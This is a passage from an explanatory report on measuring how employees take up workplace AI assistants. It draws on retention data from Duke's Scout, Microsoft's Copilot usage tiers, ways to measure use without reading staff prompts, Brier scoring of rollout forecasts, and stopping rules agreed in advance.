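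Duke University's hospitals provide a rare record of retention across several stages. Doctors, nurses and other staff first used Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patient records, in a trial and a limited launch. In July 2026 Duke opened it to doctors and some other practitioners across the whole system, but not to registered nurses. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, found that 60% of users returned in the month after their first, 48% in the third month and 46% in the sixth. A single task counted as returning.

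At the average return rate, about 1,030 of the 1,722 people who first used Scout in July would use it again in August. But return rates for each month's new users ranged from 40% to 81%, so the total could plausibly be from about 700 to 1,400. Even that range may be too optimistic, because many earlier users had worked with the development team before or joined on a colleague's recommendation.

How people use a tool early on may also help predict whether they keep using it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found in public chat logs that users who phrased their requests in more varied ways during their first few sessions kept using the chatbot for longer. Curiosity may explain both behaviors, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for employees.

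Some employers turn such signals into levels. The table compares the five tiers in Microsoft's *Copilot Usage Segments* with the five stages Young proposes as "adoption telemetry". The rows match only roughly.

| Microsoft's tier, over 12 weeks | Young's stage |
|---|---|
| Non-user: no actions | Notice: has access but has not used the tool |
| Low: at least one action | Attempt: has used it once |
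| Novice: averages at least one action | Navigate: active in at least 3 different weeks |
| Habitual: active in at least 9 weeks | Transform: active in at least 6 weeks, with 60% of sessions running to 12 or more turns and 55% of tasks successful |
| Power: habitual, with at least 15 actions a week on average | Embed: meets the Transform test and active in 90% of weeks since first use |

Microsoft bases its nine weeks on research that found habits take an average of 66 days to form. The figure probably comes from a 2010 study by Phillippa Lally and colleagues of everyday habits, such as drinking water with lunch. Habits in that study took between 18 and 254 days to form. Microsoft also says that consistent use predicts lasting use, but its page gives no data to support this.

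Another Microsoft measure, the *AI adoption category in Adoption Score*, gives full marks for using Copilot on 12 of the past 28 days. Someone who uses it every Monday is a habitual user under the tiers but scores only 33 out of 100 on this measure. A company's average score is ambiguous, because 50 could mean that everyone uses Copilot on six days or that half the staff use it on twelve and the rest never do.

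Young's stages come closer to measuring depth of use, since they require longer sessions and successful tasks. But Young has tested them only on simulated staff designed together with the thresholds, and says the thresholds are unvalidated. An employee at the medical-device company who sent all their queries in the last two weeks of each month would reach the third stage within two months. The stages also don't suit agents that run on their own, because people may open a tool less often once they trust it to work unattended.

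Young's most useful suggestion is to start from a list of everyone with access to the tool. Staff who never open it don't appear in its logs, so an analyst who works only from the logs will miss them.

### Measuring without spying

Gaming is hard to detect by counting queries, but reading them is intrusive. Gong and colleagues could identify worthless queries only because they had every query's full text. The insurer can avoid most of this problem by counting finished letters that began as drafts from the assistant, which requires no access to anyone's prompts. If it needs to examine prompts, an outside analyst could read a small random sample with the names removed.

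Young argues that employers should measure teams and never score individuals, because staff who feel watched will stop behaving naturally. By default, Microsoft's Copilot dashboard hides figures for groups of fewer than ten licensed employees. This helps, but a report that nobody in a team of twelve used the assistant still reveals what each member did. Employers should also check how their software treats people who have opted out. Microsoft notes that its AI adoption category currently does not apply the setting that excludes chosen groups of staff from such reports.

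Duke told Scout's users that it would log their use for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development. An employer that makes a similar promise has to keep managers from using the logs to rank staff. Otherwise, employees in later stages of the rollout will know to use the tool just to raise their recorded usage.

### Scoring the forecasts

The insurer should write down its forecasts before wave 1 starts and score them when the results arrive. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better.

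Suppose three forecasters predicted how many of wave 1's 100 underwriters would become regular users. One used only the base rate, one counted the volunteer pilot in full, and one gave the pilot a weight of 0.3. In the end, 52 underwriters became regular users.

| Event | Base rate only | Pilot in full | Pilot at 0.3 | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% become regular users | 27% | 95% | 75% | Yes |
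| At least 60% become regular users | 11% | 71% | 43% | No |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.12 | |

The forecaster who discounted the pilot did best. The one who counted it in full did no better than someone who answered 50% to both questions, because being confidently wrong about the 60% threshold outweighed being right about the 50% threshold. If the result had been 62%, the forecaster who counted the pilot in full would have done best by a wide margin. Both questions also depend on the same result, so they amount to one test. The insurer would need results from many rollouts to learn which weight works best, but each rollout helps it estimate the gap between pilots and rollouts that the weight depends on.

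### Deciding in advance when to stop

Once a rollout is under way, its supporters can always find a reason to continue. The insurer can guard against this by agreeing beforehand which results would change the plan:

| Result in wave 1 after eight weeks | Action |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 45% are regular users | Delay wave 2 and interview people who don't use the assistant |
| Output in weeks 5 to 8 is more than 5% below that of waiting teams | Delay wave 2 and look for the cause |
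| The share of letters needing correction is 3 points higher than in waiting teams | Stop the rollout |

The insurer should check how often each rule would lead to the wrong decision. A wave of ten teams has about a 3% chance of falling below 45% if the true rate of regular use is 58%, and about a 77% chance if the true rate is 40%. Raising the limit to 50% would catch more bad rollouts but delay more good ones.

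Adding rules makes false alarms more likely. Three independent rules that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have a 14% chance of producing at least one. Checking every week and acting on the first bad figure has a similar effect, so the insurer should set the date of the check in advance, as well as the limit. Young suggests reporting no result until a rollout has run for 60 days and covers at least 50 users. That is sensible for measures of use, but the insurer should not wait 60 days to act if an assistant puts false statements in customers' letters.

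Anyone who checked the medical-device company's logs could have seen users clustering at exactly 200 queries, but headquarters acted only after branches complained, three months into the mandate. A rule about gaming, such as a limit on the share of users who land exactly on the target, could have prompted a review sooner.

If the insurer changes the plan after wave 1, it should test the change instead of applying it everywhere. Suppose it decides wave 2 needs longer training. It can give the longer version to five randomly chosen teams and the original to the other five. Ten teams are too few to detect a small improvement, but a large one would show before wave 3 begins. The original forecast then applies only to the teams that kept the original training, and the insurer should write a new forecast for the teams with longer training before their results come in.
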